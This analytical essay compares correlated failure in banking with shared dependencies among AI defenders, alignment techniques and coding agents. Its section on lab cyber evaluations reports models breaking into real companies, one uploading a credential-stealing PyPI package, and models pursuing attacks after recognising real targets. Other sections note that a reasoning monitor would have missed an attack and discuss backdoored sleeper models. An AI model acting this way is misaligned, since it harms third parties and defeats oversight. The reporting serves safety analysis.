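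A minimum distance alone wouldn't get them there. Suppose Bank 1 moves first and puts 40% of its money in X and 60% in Y. To be 0.6 away, Bank 2 has to put everything in X. Bank 1 then fails 2.1% of the time and Bank 2 fails 10%. The expected cost to society is 0.33, compared with 0.26 at the best plain mixture, where the banks are just as far apart. The regulator would therefore have to decide which bank has to adjust, or at least discourage them from both putting most of their money in the same asset.

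The regulator would also have to decide what counts as different. Bräuning and Fillat found that banks' business loans grew more similar by rating, region and industry, but found no clear trend by maturity (the time until borrowers must repay). A regulator that looked only at maturity would have missed this convergence. Banks could also exploit whichever categories the regulator chose. Henderson and Spindler argue that restrictions on assets lead banks to rebuild the same risks in less efficient ways. For example, a bank with too many mortgages could sell them and lend the money to a fund that buys mortgages, which would change the category of its assets but leave its risk much the same.

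Another obstacle is that the rule would sometimes require a bank to become riskier. If the bank then failed, its depositors and owners would blame the supervisor, but nobody would notice the joint failure that the rule had prevented. Most supervisors also have a legal duty to keep individual banks safe and sound, and an order to take more risk would be hard to reconcile with that duty. The conflict shrinks if there are many independent assets because, as *Systemic risk from investment similarities* points out, a portfolio can reach the same level of diversification in several ways.

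Danielsson proposes a gentler approach, in which regulators license banks with different business models and write lighter rules for small or specialized ones. Supervisors would not have to order a sound bank to hold a worse portfolio. This seems more practical than requiring a minimum distance, but it would work slowly and might do little about the largest banks, which already have the widest range of businesses.

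### The rules in 2026

American regulators loosened and simplified their rules in 2026, and some of the changes could affect how similar banks are. On September 30, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to seek public comment each year on its stress-test scenarios and models, and to average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Banks that know more about the models can tailor their portfolios to them more precisely, which might make the banks more alike. But in Bräuning and Fillat's model, banks are similar partly because they all avoid assets whose performance in the test is uncertain. More openness would reduce this source of similarity, so the overall effect is hard to predict.

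In August, two other bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). That may give banks more freedom to differ, but examiners may also have less reason to ask about a position that is small at each bank and large across all of them.

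Since 2010 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary, has been able to place non-bank companies, such as insurers and investment firms, under Federal Reserve supervision if their distress could threaten the financial system. It has hardly used this power lately. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026) found that the committee responsible for these decisions had not met in five years, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Financial Stability Oversight Council explained that nobody had identified or selected a company for the committee to consider.

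In March 2026 the council proposed new guidance that would make designation rarer still. The council would first deal with risky activities across the market, and would designate a single company only if that approach couldn't or didn't adequately address the risk. It would also have to weigh costs against benefits and assess how likely the company was to get into serious trouble, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The guidance would also give companies and their regulators time to fix a problem before any designation, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). In July the U.S. Treasury said the council was still working towards a final version.

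The emphasis on activities could help with common exposures. If fifty medium-sized funds all make the same bet, none may be important enough to designate, but a rule about the bet would apply to all of them. *Systematic Regulation of Systemic Risk* (Schwarcz, 2018) had criticized the rules adopted after the crisis for concentrating on individual firms and largely ignoring markets. The test of how likely one company is to get into trouble is less promising, because that likelihood can be the same whether the company would fail alone or with all its competitors.

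## What AI defenders have in common

A regulator can judge how alike two banks are by comparing their balance sheets, though the comparison leaves a lot out. AI defenders publish nothing similar. A hospital knows which security product it pays for, but it may not know which AI model the product runs on, what data went into that model or who tested it. Two defenders can therefore depend on the same model, data or tester without knowing it.

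### Six layers of shared dependence

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sorts such dependencies into six layers. The paper is about software that AI models write, protect and test, where a tester with the same blind spots as the writer will miss the writer's mistakes. With small changes, the list also works for two separate organizations:

| Layer | What two defenders may share | How it could fail both | Does a different vendor help? |
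|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Public code, databases of known flaws, documentation | Both models learned the same idea of normal code, or the same planted files | Seldom |
| Base model | One underlying model, or two that learned from the same one | An input that fools one model fools the other | Usually |
| Vendor and training procedure | One company's safety training and tests | Both models refuse or overlook the same things | Yes |
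| Software tools around the model | Agent software, standing instructions, scanners | A wrong setting or a planted instruction affects both | Only if the tools change too |
| Method of checking | A second AI model that reviews the first one's work | The reviewer misses what the first model missed | No |
| Written standard | One framework or specification | Both overlook a danger that the standard leaves out | No |

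A new vendor has its own training procedure but may not have its own base model. Two security companies can adapt the same open-weight model and sell the results under different names. A company can also train its model on the output of another company's model, which passes on some of the original model's behavior.

Shared training data is harder to avoid, because most developers draw on the same public code and documentation. Ghanem cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker can, at modest cost, poison the huge web datasets used in training. Files planted in a popular public source could end up in the training data of several companies' models.

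Different methods of checking tend to miss different things. For the kinds of flaw they cover, programs that apply fixed rules and mathematical proofs that code meets its specification don't share an AI model's blind spots. A second AI model may well share them, since models from different companies tend to make some of the same mistakes. *Scaling Sameness*, a paper from the Australian research group Gradient Institute, warns that such a failure looks like success. If two hospitals' AI tools both pass a malicious file, their agreement looks like confirmation that the file is safe.

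The NIST framework is probably the most widely shared written standard in American cybersecurity. It divides the work into six broad functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Organizations that follow it can still differ a lot in how they defend themselves. CSIS complains that the binding rules for critical infrastructure are fragmented across sectors. That makes them harder to follow, but it also means that a mistake in one sector's rules doesn't automatically spread to the others.

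Companies and auditors often judge independence by organizational structure. Under IEEE 1012, the engineering standard that Ghanem discusses, a reviewer is independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two firms could meet all three conditions and still license the same model.

Suppose, for illustration, that a defender relies on six layers, and each layer independently has a 1% chance per year of a flaw that defeats every defender relying on it. Each defender then fails in 5.9% of years. Two defenders that share all six layers always fail together, while two that share none both fail in only 0.3% of years. If two defenders share all six layers and one changes its vendor and base model, both still fail in 4.0% of years, so the change removes about a third of the risk of joint failure. In practice some layers are much riskier than others, so a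 defender would do better to start by changing the layer most likely to fail.

A shared layer can let an attack through, break down without an attack, or be withdrawn. In 2025, for example, a study in *Science* found that several tools for screening DNA orders shared a weakness that could have let a dangerous order through. The study led to a patch.

### The CrowdStrike update

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The crashes were caused by the software meant to protect those computers, not by an attacker.

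CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that it can monitor everything else on the machine. It regularly downloads small files that describe new kinds of attack. One of that morning's files called for 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When it looked for the missing one, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had a program to check such files before release, but a bug in that program let the file through.

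The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many computers were crashing every time they restarted, before they could download the fix. Often someone had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand, which took longer if the disk was encrypted and nobody could find the key. About 99% of the affected systems were back after ten days.

Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update affected fewer than 1% of Windows machines. But CrowdStrike sold mainly to large organizations, including more than half of the Fortune 500, so the crashes reached airlines, banks, broadcasters and hospitals in many countries on the same morning. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, which insures companies against technology outages, estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion.

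Some customers ran a slightly older version of Falcon so that any faults in a new one would show up elsewhere first. This precaution didn't help, because it applied only to the program. The failure came from a layer they still shared with other customers, the files describing new attacks, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike has since started releasing such files in stages.

The computers that failed all ran CrowdStrike on Windows. Apple and Linux computers running CrowdStrike kept working, as did Windows computers with a different security product. A hospital that had split its Windows machines between two security products would have kept some of them running that morning, but it would have had to train its staff on both.

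### Nineteen days without two models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. The models were unavailable for 19 days because of government action, not a breakdown or a successful attack, and customers could do nothing to get them back sooner.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how the withdrawal affected defenders, such as a count of the security teams that relied on the two models by June or of the flaws that stayed open longer as a result. Mosk's comparison suggests that losing a model like Mythos could slow the search for flaws considerably. But CSIS judged in July that organizations had not yet widely deployed AI defenses at scale, and that the best results still came from pilots and other controlled settings. So most defenders had probably not yet built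 their daily operations around either model.

Substitutes also existed, since the order covered only two models and CSIS named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alongside Mythos as one of the most advanced. Teams could have switched, perhaps with some loss of quality, though those that had built their tools around one model would have needed longer.

An American substitute would still have left the team dependent on the same government, a dependence that Ghanem's list of layers doesn't include. One government can withdraw permission to use models from the customers of several vendors. An open-weight model on the defender's own machines, like the one Hugging Face fell back on, is much less exposed to that risk.

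### Four laboratories and one tester

Before releasing a model, AI laboratories test how well it can hack. A common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Laboratories often hire outside firms to design these exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that partners provide an independent assessment and a wider range of scenarios than the company could build alone.

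That is a reason to diversify, and other laboratories apparently agreed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all hired the same firm, Irregular. During its tests in 2026, models from all four broke into real companies' systems.

The laboratories themselves have confirmed the connection. Anthropic named Irregular on July 30. OpenAI (2026) named it on August 4 and added that Irregular had told it of related incidents at other laboratories in the same testing environment. Meta, in a statement carried by The News, blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google confirmed the connection through the press in September, and Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular then described all four companies' cases as the same issue.

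The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers had also invented a name for the target company that matched a real, little-known web address. The models stayed inside the simulated network in most runs, but in a few they went to the real site, exploited its weaknesses, took credentials and got into a production database. Irregular says that models from several customers were involved, and that most leading models could easily have broken into the site because it was so poorly protected.

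In another case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most programmers install Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which apparently treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. Claude's hidden code stole the company's credentials, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. Shared dependence on PyPI exposed these systems to the package, but it also meant that PyPI's automatic checks removed the package for everyone at once.

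Such cases were rare. Anthropic's first review found six problem runs among 141,006, and Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. But Anthropic's first known case dates from January, and nobody noticed the fault until late July. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach at first had not detected the intrusions either.

Irregular learned of the problem from Anthropic. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which had begun in a different test environment. Anthropic started checking its own records two days later, found signs of the problem and stopped all its hacking tests that day. It told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI on July 29. The public found out later. Google learned of its case at the end of July but felt that it didn't need to disclose it, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model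 hacked three other companies* (2026). In August, The Record asked Irregular whether the problem had affected any other clients, but it declined to say.

The isolation of the laboratories' test machines failed by itself. At the affected companies, ordinary defenses failed to stop an attack. The laboratories had also deliberately switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic later tested those safeguards and found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it had first reported. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

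Constantin argues that one misconfigured test environment points to a problem with managing suppliers, whereas four laboratories independently losing control of four models would tell us about what the models can do. The shared environment does explain why so many laboratories had trouble at once, but it is less convincing as a full explanation of the harm. Anthropic took a similar view in July, but revised it in September after finding that its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model recognized that its target was a real company and attacked anyway. Another stopped once it realized this, although it kept going in most reruns from earlier points in the test. The models all had the same opportunity to do damage, but they did not all respond in the same way.

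Not every incident of this kind involved Irregular. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would. It named the systems that the models could attack, but did not specify what they were allowed to do on the internet. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 unauthorized events, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and the rest by another laboratory's. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in AISI's tests. In one of its two events, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other laboratory's agent had left public. The tests began on July 25, AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. This boundary also failed by itself, but monitoring limited the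 failure to three days, compared with more than six months in Irregular's environment.

### How concentrated the market is

The best market-share figures are for endpoint security, which includes products like CrowdStrike's that protect individual computers. The market research firm IDC estimated that Microsoft had about 26% of worldwide revenue in 2023 and 29% in 2024. Gartner, which defines the market differently, put Microsoft at about 40% in 2023 and CrowdStrike second at about 15%. By either measure the market is concentrated, though no single product protects most of the world's computers.

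Revenue is a poor guide to the risk of joint failure, however, because a product on relatively few machines can still be on many of the most important ones, as CrowdStrike's was. The share of a region's hospitals or a country's airlines that rely on one product would be more useful, but nobody appears to publish that regularly.

There seem to be no public figures on which AI providers security teams use, and the closest figures cover businesses in general. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on access to language models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. If security teams buy in the same proportions and each uses a single provider, two teams picked at random would have the same provider about 28% of the time, and a failure at the largest provider would affect 40% of teams. If every team instead used all three, any two teams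 would share all their providers. Menlo's figures don't show which case is closer to the truth.

Even a survey of which products security teams use could miss much of the overlap. Two competing products may send their hardest questions to the same model, and neither vendor has to tell its customers. No public figures show how many DNA orders each screening tool handles or how much of the laboratories' outside testing each firm does. The fact that four of the best-known laboratories had all hired Irregular became public only because something went wrong.

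## Whether different AI models and safety techniques fail together

Two hospitals can buy security products from different companies, running on different AI models, and still miss the same attack. To find out how likely that is, someone has to run both products on the same cases and count how often they fail together. Software engineers began running such experiments on human-written programs in the 1980s.

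### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the versions run side by side and vote on each answer. Engineers hoped this would make critical software more reliable, because the majority would overrule a mistake in any one version. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its flaps. Swedish railways used a pair to control signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

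The promised gain depended on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for the same task, deciding from radar readings whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the task with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million more.

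Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. Drawing students from two universities didn't prevent shared failures, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved programs from both.

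The shared faults were subtle but understandable. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in close cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, not only when it is 180 degrees. That mistake made one program fail in 231 cases and another in 37, all of which were among the 231.

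Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of misdescribing it.

### Why separate work doesn't give separate failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why this happens. They gave each input a difficulty, which is the share of programmers whose programs would get it wrong. If two programmers work with no contact at all, the chance that both fail on an input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

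chance that both fail = (average failure rate)² + variance of the difficulty

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because both tend to fail on the hard inputs.

Two different checks, such as two AI tools that scan files, follow a more general rule:

chance that both miss = first miss rate × second miss rate + covariance

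The covariance is positive when the files that one tool tends to miss are also the ones that the other tends to miss. Suppose a tenth of the malicious files sent to a hospital are cleverly disguised. The hospital's first tool misses 5% of the ordinary malicious files and 55% of the disguised ones, which is 10% overall. A second tool could also miss 10% overall in quite different ways:

| Second tool | Misses ordinary files | Misses disguised files | Both tools miss |
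|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness as the first | 5% | 55% | 3.25% |
| No particular weakness | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Opposite weakness | 11% | 1% | 0.55% |

Multiplying the two miss rates gives 1% in every row, but in the top row the covariance adds 2.25 percentage points. The arithmetic is the same as for the senior note on two loans, with disguised files in place of slumps. The share of files that both tools miss also depends on the mix of files. If attackers disguised every file, 30% would get past both tools in the top row.

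In the bottom row, the tools fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that this is possible in theory if the software versions are developed using deliberately different methods. A hospital whose current tool is weak at detecting disguised files would therefore gain more from adding a tool that is good at detecting them than from adding one with an equally good overall score and the same weakness.

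Ghanem proposes a coincident-failure ratio to measure whether an AI model that writes code and another that checks it fail together. The ratio is the share of the writer's own flaws that the checker misses, divided by the share it misses of flaws that someone else planted. If the checker misses 30% of the writer's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently, and a ratio below 1 means the pair does better than that.

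A similar ratio can be calculated for the file-scanning example by dividing the share of files that both tools miss by the product of their miss rates. From top to bottom, the rows have ratios of 3.25, 1 and 0.55. Ratios from different studies are hard to compare because the highest possible value depends on how rare failures are. The ratio can be at most 10 if each tool misses 10% of files, but up to 1,000 if each misses 0.1%.

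The ratio is specific to each pair of models, so someone has to measure it again whenever either model changes. Ghanem also notes that nobody has directly measured whether related models fail together across all three jobs: writing, defending and testing software.

### The experiment repeated with AI

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 task to AI coding agents, which write, run and correct code with little human help. They used five agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with a total of 23 models. These included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Each combination of agent system and model had to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests and went on to the million tests.

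Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. But two or more failed together on 429 tests, compared with an expected 115 if their failures had been independent. Most of that 115 is due to one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and so would often have failed alongside others by chance. This makes the excess look smaller than the students'. Among the Pascal programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, compared with fewer than three expected under independence.

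The published totals exactly match a simple pattern in which 18 programs fail on the same 419 tests and two others share a further ten. The most common cause was a geometry mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many measured the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them.

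Ron and colleagues then let the programs vote in every possible group of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The share with no failures rose from 56% of programs to 68% of groups. A group still failed on all 419 tests whenever it included two of the 18 programs with the shared fault. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed about 0.3 times in a million tests.

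Much of the fall from 387 failures to 131 came from outvoting the one very bad program. Without it, the average single program fails 173 times and the average group 123 times, so voting still helped the typical program, but less than the larger drop suggests.

### What a different model or language achieves

Ron and colleagues also compared pairs of programs in which each had failed at least once. Working out the same-language row from their totals gives:

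| Pair of programs | Number of pairs | Failed on exactly the same tests | No positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent system | 52 | 65% | 12% |
| Different agent systems | 158 | 55% | 32% |
| Same language | 64 | 63% | 25% |
| Different languages | 146 | 55% | 27% |

Changing the agent system helped more than changing the language, but more than half of the pairs from different systems still failed on exactly the same tests. Each system ran its own set of models, so the difference between systems may have come from the models. None of Codex's 11 accepted programs failed, so using Codex alone would have worked better for this task than mixing the systems, though a buyer couldn't have known that in advance.

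A single geometry mistake dominates this experiment's results, so its figures may not be typical. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) instead tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three ways of wording the request. Voting in groups of five raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. If failures had been independent, voting would have raised it to roughly 95%.

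Voting therefore achieved 44% of the possible gain. When all five programs came from the same model, it achieved only 24%. Using a single language gave 37%, and using a single style of request gave 42%. Varying the model mattered most. In groups of three, all twelve models gained more from being combined with different models than with copies of themselves.

Results also depend on which models a buyer combines. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 69% of the possible gain in groups of five, the best result for any pair. Some pairs of weak models achieved much less, and one did worse with voting than without it. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, solved 97% of problems in groups of three, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%.

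Failures that looked different often had the same cause. In one problem about connected areas on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall properties, such as the grid's size, instead of working out how its contents were arranged. Similarly, two security tools could miss different files for the same reason, and an attacker who understood that reason could probably find a file that both would miss.

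Most of these twelve models were small or old by 2026, and Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models. The results show that using a different model can reduce shared failures, but they are a poor guide to how much the best current models would differ.

### Giving the same wrong answer

If two tools give different wrong answers, someone can notice the disagreement and look more closely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and four possible answers to each question, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, pairs agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong,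 compared with 13% for random choice.

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A buyer who chose them for their different brands would have gained almost no diversity.

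Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that used randomly chosen models to rank job applicants and each interviewed their top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had picked interviewees at random. Applying to many employers can therefore do little to improve an applicant's chances when the employers' models rank people similarly. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the models may have been right to agree on them, and the simulation doesn't show how much of the agreement was error.

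Goel and colleagues (2025), whose study Kim and colleagues discuss, measured how similar models are in a way that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability a model gives each answer. They too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They also found that a model acting as a judge favors models that resemble it, which makes one AI model a less reliable check on another's work.

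A forecasting study seems to show even stronger correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models act almost like a single model.

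The way the study measures error partly explains those high figures. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0. Suppose two people independently pick a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half of the answers turn out to be "yes". Their errors will have a correlation of 0.75, because both subtract the same outcomes. The three models' average correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that they think alike. All three overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", which is better evidence of a shared bias. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

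The models in the leaderboard study are also old, since the study dates from 2025. None of these studies tested security tools in daily use. The 60% figure doesn't transfer easily to those tools, because if two tools can only call a file safe or dangerous, they must agree whenever both are wrong about it.

### The choice of baseline

Any claim that models agree too often needs a baseline for how often they should agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author with the leaderboard study, reexamines that study's data and argues that the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

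A simple baseline predicts how often two models will agree from their accuracy alone. Jo and colleagues also accounted for the difficulty of each question, using a method that psychologists developed to analyze exam results, so models that all fail a hard question no longer count as unusually similar. Most of the agreement beyond the baseline disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than the new baseline predicted.

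The file-scanning example shows how this can happen. In the top row, each tool misses 55% of disguised files. Among these files, each tool is equally likely to miss a file whether or not the other misses it, and the same is true among ordinary files. The two tools are therefore independent once we account for difficulty, but together they still miss 3.25% of all files, instead of the 1% we would expect if every file were equally difficult.

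The new baseline also has a problem, because it estimates question difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, the models seemed to have almost nothing in common beyond their ability, because any question they all got wrong counted as hard. The correlation appeared when other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any correlation. They conclude that the HELM data can't settle whether its models are unusually alike. On the larger Hugging Face leaderboard, some similarity remains, and it seems to correspond to the organization or family a model came from.

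The right baseline depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to know how much a second tool will protect it should compare how often both tools miss the same file with the product of their miss rates. For that purpose, as Knight and Leveson put it, "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". A hospital that already has two tools and wonders whether a different vendor would do better needs to know why the tools fail together, because changing vendors won't help much if some files are hard for every tool.

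The programming experiments meet this standard fairly well. The joint failures happened, whatever their cause. The gap between single-model and multi-model groups also still holds, because Nogueira and colleagues compared both on the same problems. Difficulty alone can't explain the shared geometry mistake either, since all of Codex's accepted programs avoided it.

The 33% baseline for wrong answers is less reliable, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If three quarters of the mistakes on a typical question fall on one tempting answer and the rest split evenly between the other two, independent models will agree 59% of the time when both are wrong, which is close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found.

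The least certain finding is that better models are more alike. Kim et al. and Goel et al. both report it, but Nogueira et al. found that stronger models had less similar patterns of failure. When two very accurate models are both wrong, the question is probably unusually misleading, or its official answer may be wrong. Either would make good models agree even if they had not become more alike in general. It is too early to say whether shared errors will become more or less common as models improve.

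### Techniques for making one model safe

AI laboratories face the same problem when they use defense in depth, which combines several protections so that a model causes harm only if all of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten protections that each have a one in ten chance of failing, the same numbers as in the example of the ten banks. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but correlation can raise it to one in ten.

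Dung and Mai examine seven techniques for alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend:

- Human feedback: people score a model's answers, and training favors the kinds of answer that score well.
- AI feedback: another model does the scoring, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that it will learn more than the supervisor could show it.
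- Debate: two models argue opposite sides, and a human judge picks the winner.
- Iterated amplification: a person divides a hard task among weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the combined result.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and adjust them.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

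They then ask which of seven conditions could defeat each technique:

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept a costly or less capable system | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
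| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| A model applies its training dangerously in new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback has five of them. All three techniques train an existing model further and rely on a person or a model to judge its answers. They are the techniques that fit most easily into the way companies already build models. If a laboratory used all three, any one of the five weaknesses they share could defeat them all.

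Debate and representation engineering overlap much less. Only the last condition in the table could defeat both, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. When they wrote, nobody had built debate into a leading general-purpose model, so the combination is promising only in theory.

Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and it rests on their own judgment. The table includes a technique if a condition has a more than negligible chance of defeating it, which could mean 2% or 90%. The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is, so counting shared weaknesses can rank pairs of techniques wrongly. Two techniques that share five weaknesses, each arising 1% of the time, fail together about 5% of the time, while two that share a single weakness arising 10% of the time fail together twice as often.

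Some entries in Dung and Mai's table are also doubtful because they don't match the text. In the table, iterated amplification is not prone to early deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write that it may be prone to both. They also describe extreme capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, though they mark it as unclear in the table. The broad pattern among the cheap techniques doesn't depend on these entries.

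In one experiment, real safety techniques did fail together. Dung and Mai cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who studied a model with a backdoor that made it misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in its instructions. Human feedback, training on examples of good behavior and training against attacks could not reliably remove the backdoor, even in combination. The researchers had planted it deliberately, so the result shows that these techniques can share a weakness, but not how often that would happen by accident.

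### What a correlated protection is worth

A second protection can be worth adding even if it shares many of the first one's weaknesses. In the file-scanning example, adding a second tool with the same weakness cuts the share of missed files from 10% to 3.25%, a reduction of about two thirds. An independent tool would have cut it by nine tenths.

How the hospital combines the tools also matters. If either tool can block a file, adding the second can't increase the number of malicious files that get through, however similar the tools are, but it does cause more false alarms. If the tools vote instead, as the programs did, weak members can outvote a strong one, so the group can do worse than its best member.

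Correlation becomes dangerous when a defender gives up a safeguard because it believes its protections are independent. Suppose the hospital has one AI tool and a human reviewer who catches 80% of the malicious files that the tool misses, so that 2% get through. It then replaces the reviewer with a second AI tool, multiplies the two tools' miss rates and expects only 1% to get through. If the tools share the same weakness, 3.25% will get through.

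## When adopting the same protections raises the chance of joint failure

A hospital that adds a second security tool is diversifying, much as a bank does when it starts making a second kind of loan. In Wagner's model, two banks that diversify in the same way become more likely to fail together, because a bank's portfolio is an average and a heavy loss on one asset can use up the surplus on the other. Security tools rarely combine by averaging. If two hospitals adopt the same pair of tools, the effect on joint failure depends on whether one working tool is enough to protect a hospital or one failing tool is enough to compromise it.

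### When either tool can stop an attack

Suppose the same attack reaches two hospitals, and each of two tools independently has a 10% chance of missing it. If each hospital uses a different tool, each fails 10% of the time and both fail 1% of the time. Now suppose both hospitals install both tools, and either tool can block the attack. The hospitals then fail only when both tools miss, which happens 1% of the time, and they always fail together. Each hospital's own risk has fallen from 10% to 1%, but the risk of joint failure is still 1%.

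So the banking result doesn't apply to protections that back one another up. In the unit square, banks that split their holdings evenly between the two assets fail in a triangle that covers the corner where both assets do badly and extends beyond it. Hospitals with both tools fail only in the corner where both tools fail, and two hospitals with one tool each would also fail together there.

Adding the second tool doesn't make joint failure more likely even if the tools share a weakness. If 3.25% of attacks get past both tools, as with the similar tools in the file-scanning example, the hospitals fail together 3.25% of the time whether each has one tool or both. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models defense in depth by multiplying the layers' chances of missing an attack. With similar layers, that calculation makes each hospital look safer than it is.

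Adding copies of one tool helps much less than adding different tools. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists, considers a firm that averages the readings of *N* AI monitors built on the same model. If the monitors' errors have correlation *r*, the variance of the average's error is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*N* times that of a single monitor. If *r* is 0.5, ten monitors cut the variance by 45%, and no number of monitors can cut it by more than half.

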